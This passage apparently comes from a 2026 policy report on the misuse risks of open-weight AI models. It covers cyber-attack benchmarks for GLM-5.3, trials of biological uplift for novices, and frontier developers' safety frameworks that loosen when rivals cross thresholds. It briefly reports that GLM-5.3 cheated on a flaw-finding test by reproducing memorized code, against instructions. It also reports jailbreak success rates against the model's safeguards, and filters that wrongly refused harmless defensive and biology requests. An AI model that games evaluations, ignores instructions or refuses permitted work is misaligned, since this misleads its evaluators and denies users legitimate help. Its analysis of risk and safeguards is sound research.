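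Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had reason to stress the danger of a free rival, but other testers also found a large jump. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security company Irregular tested the model on 13 simulated attacks that drew on real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none and completed three at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model.

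Irregular also found a reason to distrust some high scores. In a separate test, it planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model had memorized in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed. The model repeatedly wrote out memorized code even when Irregular told it not to. A model that has memorized the original code can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, but this would not help it find a flaw that was already in the original. Closed models also rely on memorized code, so the finding is more a reason to discount all models' scores for finding flaws than to think the gap between open and closed models is wider.

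The research group Epoch AI combines several cyber tests into one index, and GLM-5.3 looks less advanced on it. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places the model where the best closed models stood 6 to 7 months earlier.

| Test | Open-weight model | Roughly equal to | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |
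| CAISI, combined cyber tests | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| Fasano and colleagues, building exploits | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | Under 5 months |
| Barry, combined cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Earlier closed models | 6 to 7 months |

The last two rows probably differ because Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 for security work. A developer can catch up in one skill well before it catches up overall, and a dangerous capability threshold usually concerns one skill. A government that planned its defences around the average lag would have expected a model equal to Mythos Preview one or two months later than it arrived.

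Fasano and colleagues also tried to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards. Simple techniques worked between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, but the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Even safeguards that fail 64% of the time offer little protection, because an attacker can try again. The researchers acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities also help defenders, but they expect the model to add significantly to what malicious users can do.

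### Lambert's prediction

By early October the weights had been public for more than five weeks, and no serious attack had been publicly attributed to GLM-5.3.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, concluded from this on 6 October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April. He argued that there would have been more security incidents, but that they would have looked like an acceleration, not a new kind of danger. People who feared open-weight models had in effect predicted unprecedented harm to digital infrastructure, and Lambert expected that prediction to turn out wrong.

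In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) later listed some of the warnings he had in mind. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said in April that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster". Anthropic had written more cautiously that the fallout from such capabilities spreading "could be severe".

Five weeks without a disaster are weak evidence against either warning. Suppose that releasing the weights created a 90% chance of disaster within a year, with the risk constant throughout. The chance of seeing no disaster in the first 39 days would still be about 78%. If the yearly chance were 5%, the chance of seeing none in that period would be more than 99%. Attackers also need time to set up a new tool, which makes the first weeks even less informative.

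Lambert's comparison has another weakness. He asked about an open-weight Mythos in April but observed a similar model at the end of August, after Mozilla and other companies had repaired many of the flaws in their software. A calm September might mean that the danger was small, or that the preparation window had worked. The window can't fully explain the calm, though, because open-source maintainers had patched only a small share of the flaws they knew about.

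Anterola and colleagues estimate that a downloadable model at Mythos Preview's level would do $135.8 billion of harm a year, compared with a world without AI, which gives a rough figure for Lambert's scenario. The table subtracts the harm attackers could already do with the best model available to them at the time. It assumes that GLM-5.2 did twice the harm expected of a model below the threshold, because anyone could download it.

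| Period in 2026 | Best model already public | Extra harm per year | Extra harm in the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 23 April | Models below the threshold | $85.9 billion | $3.8 billion |
| 23 April to 16 June | GPT-5.5 | $79.9 billion | $11.8 billion |
| 16 June to 28 August | GLM-5.2 | $36.0 billion | $7.2 billion |

The total is about $23 billion, or nearly 5% of the $500 billion that the researchers assume the world loses to cybercrime each year. A loss of that size fits Lambert's description of an acceleration, but avoiding it would still be worth a great deal. The inputs are guesses, and the total leaves out any benefit to defenders.

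The same figures may explain why September looked normal. GLM-5.3 would add about $3 billion of harm a month to what GLM-5.2 already made possible. Ordinary cybercrime costs about $42 billion a month on the same assumptions, and nobody measures it accurately enough to notice a 7% rise within weeks.

### Black October

The calm ended soon after Lambert's post. In October, researchers and companies disclosed critical vulnerabilities in quick succession, including one called PHP2Shell and another in GitLab, a platform where developers store and manage code. Reports of break-ins also rose. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals amid suspicions that hackers had stolen billions. The Wall Street Journal reported that the specialists who respond to cyberattacks were under strain. Lambert took this as a sign that the system was working.

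People discussing the events of October often confused disclosed flaws, exploited flaws and damage. A disclosure can be good news, because it usually means that someone found the flaw and told the people who can repair it. A flaw is exploited when an attacker uses it, and the damage depends on what the attacker reached and how quickly the victim responded.

| What happened | Evidence | Link to an AI model |
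|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | A steep rise, including PHP2Shell and GitLab | Closed models found many of the year's flaws, but Lambert names no model for these two |
| Attacks built in tests | Epoch AI's Firefox attack, and 50 exploits in Anthropic's test | GLM-5.3 |
| Flaws exploited by criminals | More reported break-ins in October | None established |
| Damage | Suspected theft of billions at Binance | None established |

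The best-documented link between AI and the disclosures is Project Glasswing, which used a closed model and sent thousands of reports to open-source maintainers. VulnCheck found that attackers had used hardly any of the published flaws it credited to Anthropic, so disclosure on this scale can lead to very little exploitation, at least when defenders hear about the flaws first.

Duplicates among Anthropic's findings jumped in the autumn, which Garrity attributes to other people finding the same flaws. This suggests wider use of such models. The jump came soon after GLM-5.3's weights became public, which is consistent with many people using that open model, but the timing fits GPT-5.5 or Fable 5 equally well. The people finding the flaws may also have been defenders.

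Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. This is the clearest demonstration of what the open model makes possible, and it is more worrying because Firefox's developers had used their head start better than almost anyone. Lambert stresses that an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page, so finding the exploit is only one step towards causing harm.

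The lack of attacks traced to GLM-5.3 is only weak evidence that attackers aren't using it. Anthropic can inspect the records of its own service, which is how it has documented criminals and spies using Claude. Z.ai has no such records for copies of GLM-5.3 that run on other people's machines. Even if attackers used both models equally, the public record would show many more cases involving Claude. A better test would compare total losses with the trend from before August, but those figures arrive late, and they can't separate the effect of open models from that of closed ones.

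Lambert revisited his prediction on 30 October. He still largely stood by it but admitted he was nervous. He now expected the software industry to go through a forced and expensive change in how it works. He said he should have been clearer about what "fine" meant, because by using the word he had undersold what was coming to people who had not expected turbulence. He also gave more credit to the AI safety researchers who had described a new era of instability without predicting collapse.

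After the revision, the disagreement is narrower than it was in early October. Neither Lambert nor his more careful critics expected digital infrastructure to fail within weeks, and both expect more attacks and a costly period of repair. They disagree about how likely a much worse event is, and the events of October provide little evidence about that. The theft at Binance was a serious crime if it was as large as people suspected, but cryptocurrency companies suffered huge thefts long before these models existed.

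### Whether restriction disarms defenders

Lambert thinks open models provide some balance between attack and defence. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) goes further and argues that restricting AI makes people less safe. The same model can find a flaw for an attacker or a defender, so Saxe thinks the outcome depends on which side adopts it faster, and that defenders have several advantages. There are more of them, they have more computing power, and they can check their software before they release it.

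Saxe also thinks defenders have more to gain from better AI tools, because the strongest attackers, who are skilled and well funded, can already break into almost any organisation without AI. Those attackers avoid closed models because the developers watch for misuse, so a rule that limits closed models mainly affects defenders, while attackers carry on with open ones. Saxe wrote this just as the June order against Anthropic was ending.

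A case reported by Axios in August fits the argument. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to deal with a security breach after the safeguards on American models blocked its requests. Investigating an attack can look much like carrying one out, so a filter meant to stop attackers may also block their victims. One case does not show how often this happens, but developers miss such cases when they count only the harmful requests they have stopped.

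The main reply to Saxe is that repairing software takes longer than attacking it. A defender has to confirm the flaw, write a patch, check that it breaks nothing and persuade users to install it, while an attacker needs only one working exploit and one user who has not updated. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, predicted in April that such models would shorten the time between a flaw's discovery and its exploitation. Attackers would then make more use of known but unrepaired flaws.

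Glasswing supports this reply for software that volunteers maintain, because they could not keep up with the flaws Anthropic reported. Giving more people a tool that finds flaws would have added to their backlog. Companies that control their own code did far better. Saxe's argument is therefore strong for a bank or a cloud provider with its own engineers, but weaker for a hospital that runs old software and has to wait for someone else to fix it.

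Saxe acknowledges that finding flaws is only part of the problem, because most break-ins depend on old weaknesses such as missing login checks, outdated software and accounts with too many privileges. He wants defenders to use AI to clear this backlog as well. That could work, but it requires money and staff at organisations that have neglected these problems for years, and faster attackers will continue to exploit the weaknesses in the meantime.

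Saxe's proposal for closed models is also less permissive than his criticism of restriction suggests. He wants them to be widely available, but with monitoring, abuse detection and a rapid response to abuse. This keeps the feature that he says discourages attackers. His proposal is closer to Anthropic's release of Fable 5 than to an unfiltered release, although Fable 5's filters may refuse more defensive work than he would accept.

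Saxe wants American companies to release stronger open models, and accepts that some attackers would benefit. He thinks it would be far more dangerous if most of the AI running on other countries' servers came from developers the Chinese government indirectly controls. An American model as strong as GLM-5.3 would give attackers little they did not already have, but a much stronger one would add new risk.

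Saxe also doubts that anyone can stop the spread, because that would require the United States and China to cooperate more closely than they have on other disputes. Lawfare made a similar argument in July, calling trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urging governments to strengthen their defences. GLM-5.3 partly supports this view, since nothing Anthropic or the US government did to Mythos stopped Z.ai from matching it at building exploits. But defenders did get more than four months, and delaying a model may be worthwhile even if stopping it is impossible.

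### Removing the skill and keeping the model

Moonshot, another Chinese developer, tried to hold back the dangerous skill and release everything else. It released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, during Black October, after removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%. In preliminary tests by CAISI and AISI, Kimi K3 was also weak at building exploits.

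Kimi K3.1 Pro gained 48 percentage points over its predecessor with the filter and would have gained 57.5 without it, so the filter removed about a sixth of the improvement. It probably didn't remove more because hacking draws on general abilities that Moonshot wanted its model to have, such as reading code, planning and correcting mistakes. A developer can leave out descriptions of attacks and still sell a good programming assistant, but not if it also leaves out programming.

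The cut looks larger when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. This could matter in a long attack where every step has to work. If an attack had ten independent steps, each as hard as a task on the test, the unfiltered model would complete it about 37% of the time and the filtered one about 12%. Real attackers can retry a failed step, so filtering would help less in practice.

Unlike blocking the whole model, filtering lets people keep using it for research, writing and most programming. It mainly hurts defenders, who need some of the same skills as attackers. The gain in safety is limited while anyone can download GLM-5.3, because an attacker who finds Kimi K3.1 Pro unhelpful can switch. Filtering would do more good if other open-weight developers did it too, or if Moonshot's next model would otherwise be clearly the best hacking tool available.

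Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Since then, anyone with enough computing power has been able to train the model further. Much of the material that Moonshot removed is public, so a determined group could try to teach it to the model again, and Moonshot would have no way of knowing.

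## Biological weapons, where defences take years

In the nearly five months between Mythos Preview and the publication of GLM-5.3's weights, companies with their own engineers fixed a good deal of software. Biological defences take longer because people have to test, manufacture and distribute vaccines. A short delay therefore gives less protection against biological weapons than against cyberattacks, yet a single successful biological attack could kill millions of people. The value of blocking another model depends on how much that model would help an attacker, which is hard to measure.

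### Warning levels reached without proof

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with extra safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), against universal jailbreaks and theft of the model's weights (Newman, Raman and colleagues, *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, 2025). According to *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?*, the company said it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, though it had not shown that the model could do so. Part of the evidence was a planning trial, which *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists among earlier studies. Participants with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it. The ratio was 1.70 for the smaller Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released under its ordinary safeguards.

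OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate software for its user. It treated the system as High in biology, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help to create a known biological or chemical threat. Anterola and colleagues record that OpenAI did the same with GPT-5 in August, while stating that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level.

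This kind of caution is fairly easy for a company that runs a model on its own servers, since it can add filters now and relax them if the concern proves unfounded. A developer of open-weight models has a harder choice, because it can't take a model back if someone proves it dangerous after release, but it may never release one if it waits for proof that the model is safe.

Anthropic has since become more definite. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the company judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It also judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model falls short of the company's higher threshold, which is replacing the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as High but calls its biological help modest. In November 2025 Google placed Gemini 3 Pro below Google's threshold,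 although it words that threshold much like the other two companies' lower ones.

Anthropic has had trouble defining its higher threshold. In April 2026 it wrote that, on a literal reading of the threshold, "many models already" gave significant help to people working on novel weapons. It said this reading did not capture the risk it cared about and that it would probably revise the wording. By August, its *Risk Report* (2026) listed an updated threshold. A government could not easily use such an unsettled threshold to block another company's model.

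### Open-weight models on the same tests

Open-weight models now beat human experts on tests of the knowledge that developers worried about in 2025. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, the company's first open-weight model, with twelve others on four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity research group.

| Test | Human experts | Beam | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
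| Molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% |
| Advanced biology problems | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% |
| Virology troubleshooting, text questions only | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 31% | 61% | 61% |

On the first and last tests, the experts answered only questions in their own fields, which gave them an advantage. All thirteen models beat the experts on the pathogen questions, and the top five models scored within one percentage point of one another.

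Anterola and colleagues report that Opus 4 scored about 35% on the virology test. The open-weight scores come from a newer version of the test without the questions that need images, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but experts scored about the same on both versions, roughly 22% and 21%. If Anthropic couldn't rule out danger from Opus 4, the developers of the best open-weight models probably can't rule it out for theirs.

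Reflection AI rates Beam's biological risk as Limited, meaning that the model doesn't materially add to the threat from comparable open-weight models. The rating is reasonable on that baseline, because anyone who couldn't get Beam could download Kimi K3 instead. It would be much harder to defend on a pre-AI baseline, such as the one in OpenAI's definition of High, which compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021.

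The models differ more in what they refuse. Of the 398 dangerous requests in SecureBio's set, the best open-weight model refused 77.1% and Beam refused 64.6%, but ten of the thirteen models refused 35.9% or less. Beam still answered 97.2% of harmless biology questions, so a developer can train a model to be more careful without making it useless to students. This training offers limited protection once the weights are public, because *The Open-Weight Problem* points out that skilled users can often remove it.

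### What novices managed with help

High scores on written tests don't show that a model can help a novice in a laboratory. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), but nobody knew whether a novice could turn such advice into results. Developers still relied heavily on written tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded question-and-answer tests made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

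*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial published by then. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus. Participants had to work out the methods themselves. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best AI models of mid-2025, without the models' safety filters, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

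Four people in the group with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the group without it (6.6%). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source.

So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group to finish. At the actual rate, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI usually got further through each task, even when they didn't finish. A combined analysis suggests that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would make AI a slight hindrance, to 2.62.

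AI helped much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Participants knew which group they were in, which may have exaggerated the effect, and none of them had to make anything work in a laboratory.

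Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, argue that the need for laboratory practice, which written advice can't replace, explains only part of the difference between the two trials. With colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, they re-examined one task from the laboratory trial. Participants first had to choose suitable materials, which they could do on a computer, and then carry out the experiment. The original records indicated that 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials but only 12 completed the task, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle.

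However, the participants' notebooks showed that only 29 people had used materials and a method that could have worked. If 12 of them succeeded, the success rate for the practical work was as high as 41%. The models in the trial had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered. The 2025 trial is therefore a weak reason for confidence about current models, although how much more they would help in a laboratory is still a guess.

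In a small trial before it released Beam, Reflection AI gave twenty people without science backgrounds five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus, with no laboratory work. The ten who used Beam averaged 0.4 points and the ten who used Kimi K3 averaged 6.6, but nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help.

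That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't measure how much either model helped. One Kimi K3 user scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total. The company treats this person as an outlier, but the threat comes from unusual people, and an average can hide one user in ten who gets much further than the rest.

Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that help for experts matters more, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than beginners because they ask better questions and can spot bad answers. In Anthropic's tests of complete plans, which use a different measure from the 2025 trial, the ratio rose from 1.82 with Opus 4 to 1.97 with Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues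 warn that the samples are so small that these changes could be noise.

### How biology differs from software

An old hacking model gradually becomes somewhat less useful to criminals as people patch the programs it can attack. People can't update their bodies in the same way. If an open-weight model published in 2026 can help someone make a known pathogen, that help may still be dangerous in 2046 unless people have been vaccinated or have other protection by then.

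Defenders also get less help from the same model in biology than in cybersecurity. A model that finds a software flaw can often help repair it the same day, but one that helps design a vaccine speeds up only one part of a long process. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. This was extraordinarily fast for a vaccine, yet millions of people died before they could get one.

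A short delay is less valuable when defences take years to build. If better stockpiles, cleaner indoor air and faster vaccine production take five years, a five-month delay provides only a twelfth of the time needed. Governments would have to block further AI systems for years, and build defences during that time, to gain much. A long block is harder to enforce and holds back useful work for longer.

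Governments can't rely on early incidents to learn whether they chose correctly. Software companies face attacks every day, so they can notice when criminals become more capable and adjust. Sophisticated biological attacks have been too rare to give governments the same warning. A year without a biological attack after a model's release would therefore be even weaker evidence of safety than the quiet September after GLM-5.3.

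When people use a model through a company, the company at least has records to investigate, which it would not have if they ran an open-weight model themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) counts five such cases. The company's findings don't establish that any of these people intended to make a weapon.

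### Obstacles outside the model

An attacker has to carry out a plan as well as make one. Suppose a novice has an 80% chance of making a workable plan from the internet, and then a 1% chance of carrying it out. The overall chance of success is 0.8%. Perfect advice about the plan would raise that only to 1%, while help that doubled the chance of carrying out the plan would raise it to 1.6%. Laboratory trials are therefore better evidence of the danger than written tests.

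Forecasters also expect other obstacles to partly offset AI's effect on the risk. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters what would follow if a future laboratory trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

These obstacles may not last. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience among SecureBio scientists and warn against counting on attackers' inexperience. They think the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills. Anterola and colleagues add that automated laboratories may take over some of the practical work, and that attackers can often obtain materials in several ways. Controlling one supplier may just send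 them to another.

Governments can still make materials harder to get. Companies that make custom DNA can check their customers and screen their orders. Longterm Wiki's *Bioweapons* puts the detection rate at 97% after a recent fix to the screening software. That detection rate would stop many careless attackers, but a determined one can try again or look for a supplier that doesn't screen. Gounder also describes gaps in American rules on screening and risky research.

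Such controls work best against people acting alone. According to the policy analysis summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), governments may be able to cut lone attackers off from information and materials, but they mostly have to deter state programmes. State programmes already have trained staff and laboratories, so blocking an open-weight model would do the most good against small groups that have some skill but lack expert advice.

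Model restrictions also hinder some medical research. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says these models have suggested new hypotheses and sped up work on treatments. At launch, Fable 5's filters sometimes stopped harmless requests. Two months later Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%, as Constantin reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic kept its restrictions on virology and toxicology, which affect some researchers who work on vaccines and antidotes.

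Biomedical organisations can apply for access to the less restricted version, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Vetting means the restrictions hinder large hospitals and drug companies less. It may do little for small laboratories that can't pay for the model, or for researchers who need to run it on their own computers to keep patients' data private.

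### A pandemic that costs $10 trillion

Suppose that each unsafeguarded system adds 0.01 percentage points to the annual chance of a pandemic that costs $10 trillion. Two million deaths, valued at $5 million each, would alone account for that loss. Blocking one such system would then be worth 0.0001 × $10 trillion, or $1 billion a year, before subtracting lost benefits and other costs.

| Added chance per year | $1 trillion pandemic | $10 trillion pandemic | $100 trillion pandemic |
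|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion |
| 0.01% | $100 million | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| 0.1% | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |

Changing either assumption tenfold changes the answer tenfold, and changing both in the same direction changes it a hundredfold. A block worth $100 million a year would be a mistake if it cost one million people more than $100 each a year, but one worth $10 billion a year could be worthwhile even if it cost them several thousand dollars each.

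The middle figure is far smaller than the $67.9 billion a year in cyber harm that Anterola and colleagues estimate for public access to a model at Mythos Preview's level. Even if defenders stopped all the added phishing, fraud and ordinary malware, about $18 billion a year of that harm would remain. At the middle probability, a pandemic would have to cost about $180 trillion for its expected harm to reach $18 billion a year. A terrible worst case therefore does not by itself justify blocking AI systems from crossing a biological threshold.

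Some forecasts imply a greater danger. Longterm Wiki describes a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which experts put the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% with more capable AI. Safeguards could bring the risk back close to its original level. If thirteen open-weight models contributed equally to the increase of 1.2 percentage points, each would add about 0.09 points, nine times the middle assumption. But the thirteenth model may add almost nothing if the first twelve give the same advice.

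Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, would use estimates like these to set a tax. A developer would pay according to how much its product could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, and could reduce the bill by helping to prevent their spread. In the middle case the tax would be $1 billion a year, so a developer would go ahead only if it expected to earn more than that. The tax would encourage developers to add safeguards without banning anything. It works better for a company that sells access to its model than for one that publishes the weights, because the risk from published weights continues even if the developer goes bankrupt and stops paying. Pan and Cheng also accept that the risks may be impossible to quantify precisely.

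Based on the table, the case for blocking another open-weight model that merely matches Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 is weak, since attackers already have those. The case would be much stronger for a model that could replace the experts needed to create a new weapon. Anthropic thinks its own models have not reached that level. If a well-guarded closed model reaches that level first, the first open-weight model to match it would add nearly all of the danger from misuse.

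## Company rules that loosen when a rival has crossed

Reflection AI could rate Beam's biological risk as Limited because anyone could already download similar models. Larger developers have put similar reasoning into their safety frameworks, the documents in which they set dangerous capability thresholds and promise safeguards. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published one. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, found that at least six of them, including Microsoft and Amazon, referred explicitly or implicitly to the risk their models add beyond that from rivals' existing models.

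### What each company requires

The entries for Google DeepMind and Meta give the wording that Williams and colleagues found in October 2025.

| Company | Framework | When a rival's model matters |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Version 2, April 2025 | A rival has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by the risk that others' models already pose |
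| Google DeepMind | Version 3.0, September 2025 | Public models with similar abilities have weaker security |
| Meta | First version, February 2025 | The catastrophe could happen without Meta's model |

The strictest conditions are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) still called the foundation of its approach in May. Before lowering any safeguard, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and conclude that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share evidence that they are stronger.

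OpenAI can easily keep its safeguards stronger than a careless rival's. If its safeguards stop 99 of every 100 harmful requests and the rival's stop 50, OpenAI could weaken its own until they stop only 51 and still be ahead, but it would let through 49 times as many harmful requests as before. Most of the protection therefore comes from the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition.

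Anthropic has changed its position the most. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that in its first policy, from September 2023, the company promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It would loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. The exception in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was much wider, allowing the company to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

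Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, which made the exception unnecessary. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December, separates what the company plans to do in any case from stricter standards it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the stricter standards that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", so it can depart from them even if no rival has crossed a threshold.

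If Anthropic judges the industry's risk to be high and goes ahead partly because of what rivals are doing, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with theirs, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve the risk report.

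The current policy also promises more caution in two cases. Anthropic will delay a "highly capable" model until it can make a strong case for safety if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay if every competitor at that level has strong safeguards and its own are worse. It doesn't promise to delay when a careless rival is close behind, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations.

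These promises may soon matter. "Highly capable" refers to Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which can be met if AI's contribution to research roughly doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a 10 November securities filing in which Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". To trigger the first promise, Anthropic would also need clear evidence that it has a lead, which would be hard to produce because OpenAI matched or passed Anthropic's restricted models within weeks.

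Google DeepMind's exception mainly covers security against theft of a model's weights. The company may accept weaker security for a model that can do little more than public models with weaker security. In February 2025 it went further, writing that its adoption of its safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it removed that sentence in September.

Meta needs no separate exception because its threshold already takes other models into account. A model counts as critical only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two models could each help a terrorist equally well, neither is critical. Williams and colleagues compare this reasoning to the case of a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can say that the worker would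 have fallen ill without exposure at that mine, but some courts would still hold all five owners liable.

### The European code

Developers can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. The code's security rules seem to work like Google DeepMind's exception, since Williams and colleagues read them as allowing comparisons with open-weight models. Guarding weights closely does little good if anyone can download a better model. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether a company may use a rival's model to justify weaker safeguards against misuse.

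The code lets a developer do less testing on a new model if it is at least as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment. A careless rival's model would not qualify for the comparison. European transport regulators similarly require a new system to be no more dangerous than the best existing ones. Both rules use something safe as the reference point, unlike OpenAI's clause, which applies when the reference point is dangerous.

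### The case for loosening

A company that keeps strict safeguards on its model may achieve very little if an equally good model has none. If 90% of the attackers it turns away use the other model instead, its safeguards prevent only a tenth of the harm they would prevent if there were no alternative, but cost the company just as much. They also still block some legitimate users, who then have a reason to switch to the other model too.

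Precautions can set a company back considerably. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring of models in training and research takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. According to Amodei, Anthropic lost a good part of a several-month lead by restricting Mythos.

Anthropic's main argument is that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if "competitors are blazing ahead", a remark repeated in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

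Karnofsky, who judges safeguards by weighing the damage they prevent against the burden they impose, advocated for the February change. He thinks such specific commitments were a mistake and prefers ambitious public goals. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to proceed when it would be dangerous. Both descriptions are fair. A promise to stop regardless of what others do is most valuable when stopping would hurt the company, and Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it withdrew the promise before the situation it feared had arisen.

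OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is some evidence that a leading company can slow down alone. After finding early signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach its Critical level for cybersecurity, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It did not make either step depend on its rivals. But the pause was short, and OpenAI was acting partly to protect its research systems from its own models, a danger that a rival's carelessness would not have reduced.

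### Judging a rival's model

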